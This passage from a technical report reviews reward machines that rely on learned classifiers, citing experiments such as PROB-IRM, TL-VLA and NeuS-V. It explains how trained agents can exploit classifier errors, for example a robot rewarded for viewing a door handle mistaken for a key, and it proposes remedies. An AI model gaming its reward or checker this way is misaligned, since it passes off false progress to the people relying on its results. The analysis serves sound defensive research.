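*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extends PROB-IRM to continuous movement. In its WaterWorld tasks, an agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. PROB-IRM solved all three tasks when 100%, 90% or 80% of reports from the first event's sensor were correct. ISA, a similar method that treats every report as correct, did much worse with noise.

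At 80%, OfficeWorld agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but they began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five, because error-free traces become exponentially rarer as the sequence grows.

Most of these tests use simulated sensors with a fixed error rate, so the agent can't seek out situations where the sensors are more likely to be wrong. One test is closer to the subject of this report because it uses trained classifiers as sensors. Parac and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 1,000 random episodes and used them for the coffee task. The classifiers' average F1 ranged from 0.59 for decorations, which the agent must avoid, to 0.95 for mail. Both PROB-IRM and an agent with a handwritten machine had mediocre performance, so knowing the correct formula did not compensate for the classifiers' errors.

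When all the coffee task's sensors had simulated noise, PROB-IRM outperformed the handwritten machine, even though the handwritten machine was correct. False reports of coffee and of the office kept raising the handwritten machine's belief that the task was complete, which could end an episode too early. The learned machine's belief rose more slowly.

PROB-IRM also uses independent belief updating, and its reward rises with the belief that the task is complete. Parac and colleagues show that two further reports from the same cell can raise an agent's belief that it has coffee from 65% to 96% without any new information. They found little effect in their experiments, but an agent would have more opportunity to raise its reward this way if its camera made the same mistake whenever it saw the same object.

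### Learning predicates and following formulas

Some systems train the classifier and the policy together. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent camera-like images and a formula, such as one requiring it to reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order without touching lava. The agent receives 1 when it satisfies the formula, −1 when it makes satisfaction impossible and 0 otherwise. From these rewards alone, a network learns which images show which object. The agents did nearly as well as agents given correct labels, including on formulas they had not trained on.

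Training on many formulas makes reasoning shortcuts less likely, as does training on varied captions. The rewards also come from the environment's correct labels, so the agent gets no reward for a false detection. A robot in a real kitchen would need another source of rewards.

A robot can also take a formula as its instruction without receiving a reward for satisfying it. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a vision-language-action model, which maps images and a task description to a robot's movements. The system, TL-VLA, takes a formula such as "eventually, the cup is on the tray and the drawer is closed" instead of the usual sentence. It learns by imitating demonstrations, and the simulator checks whether the robot succeeded.

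On CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot has to complete five tasks in a row, the results depended mainly on pretraining.

| Version | Completed all five tasks |
|---|---|
| Sentences, no robot pretraining | 48.6% |
| Formulas, no robot pretraining | 30.8% |
| Formulas, pretrained to predict robot actions | 54.5% |
| Formulas, also pretrained on the formulas' meaning and structure | 62.3% |

Replacing sentences with formulas made the untrained model worse, so formulas help only after the model has learned to use them. On LIBERO-Mem, a benchmark of multi-stage tasks, the fully pretrained version succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 45% for a version that used sentences.

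With imitation, no classifier decides the reward, so the robot isn't rewarded for fooling one. The drawback is that TL-VLA never outputs a truth value for "the drawer is closed", so an engineer can't look up which predicate the robot got wrong.

Video generators can also use a formula as feedback. A checking program like NeuS-V can find the event that makes a generated clip fail, and the generator can then redo those frames until the clip passes. Suppose the checker accepts 95% of correct clips and 5% of incorrect ones. If half of the generator's attempts are correct, 95% of the accepted clips are correct. For a harder prompt, where 10% of attempts are correct, that share falls to 68%, and where 1% are correct, it falls to 16%. The checker's approval is therefore least reliable for the prompts on which the generator fails most often. Edits that specifically target the checker's score could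 make its approval even less reliable.

### Why ordinary error rates do not carry over

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. It can apply to learned predicates because their error rates are averages over a set of test images. Optimisation changes which images the network receives, favouring those on which an error raises the reward.

Suppose 10,000 views are possible while the key robot's gripper is empty, and the network reports a key in 100 of them. A robot that moves at random gets a false report in about 1% of frames. A trained robot needs to reach only one of those 100 views, and can then get a false report in every frame. If better training reduces the 100 views to one, the ordinary false positive rate falls to 0.01%, but the trained robot's rate can still be 100%. The risk depends on whether the robot can reach an error more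 easily than it can do the task.

A conformal guarantee computed before training doesn't cover the trained robot, because the robot's runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. The change in the distribution of runs can also be too large to allow for.

The argument shows only that exploitation is possible. In the robot-car task that Li and colleagues used, the car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. It learned to do this well with all three methods, although two of them, thresholding and belief updating, estimated progress poorly on random drives. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks were least certain near the distance at which a touch counts, and that the car learned to avoid the resulting errors by driving closer to the pillar.

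The source of the reward explains much of the difference. The car lost reward whenever its estimate led it to the wrong pillar, so it gained by making its observations clearer. Li and colleagues prove that, when the reward comes from correct labels, the choice of network affects how easily the agent finds the optimal behaviour but not which behaviour is optimal. When the network's own output determines the reward, as with the key, the choice of network can also change which behaviour is optimal.

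### Remedies and the evidence for them

Keeping beliefs about the machine's state has the most experimental support. In Traffic Light, it stopped the vehicle from reversing through red lights, and PROB-IRM's results show that it can cope with substantial random noise. The mining and Kitchen failures show that the beliefs must also account for repeated errors. State prediction does this, given enough correctly labelled episodes. Beliefs don't protect against a confident mistake by the network. If the network gives the brass handle a score of 0.99, the belief will assign a probability close to 1 to the robot having the key.

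An engineer can also evaluate the trained system with a separate network that played no part in training. If the first network classifies an object as a key and the second classifies it as a door handle, their verdicts differ and reveal the problem. None of the experiments in this section tested this. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that the second network will miss some exploits, especially if it comes from the same family as the first. The engineer also has to keep it out of every decision about training. For example, an engineer who trains 100 robots and keeps the one that the second network rates highest is optimising against that network too.

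The available evidence is discouraging for what seems the most direct remedy, retraining the classifier on images that the learner finds. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues kept retraining the networks on correctly labelled data from the agent's own behaviour, but the vehicle still reversed through red lights and the cleaning robot still stayed outside the kitchen. More data could not help, because images from a reversing vehicle never show the light, nor do images from outside the kitchen show the dishes.

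The brass handle differs because a person can see in the image that it isn't a key. Retraining should fix that error, but the robot may then find another, and the engineer would have to label new images and retrain each time. For this task, adding a contact sensor to the gripper would take less work. The machine could then give the reward for the key only after the sensor confirms that the robot is holding something, so the robot would get no reward for looking at a door handle.
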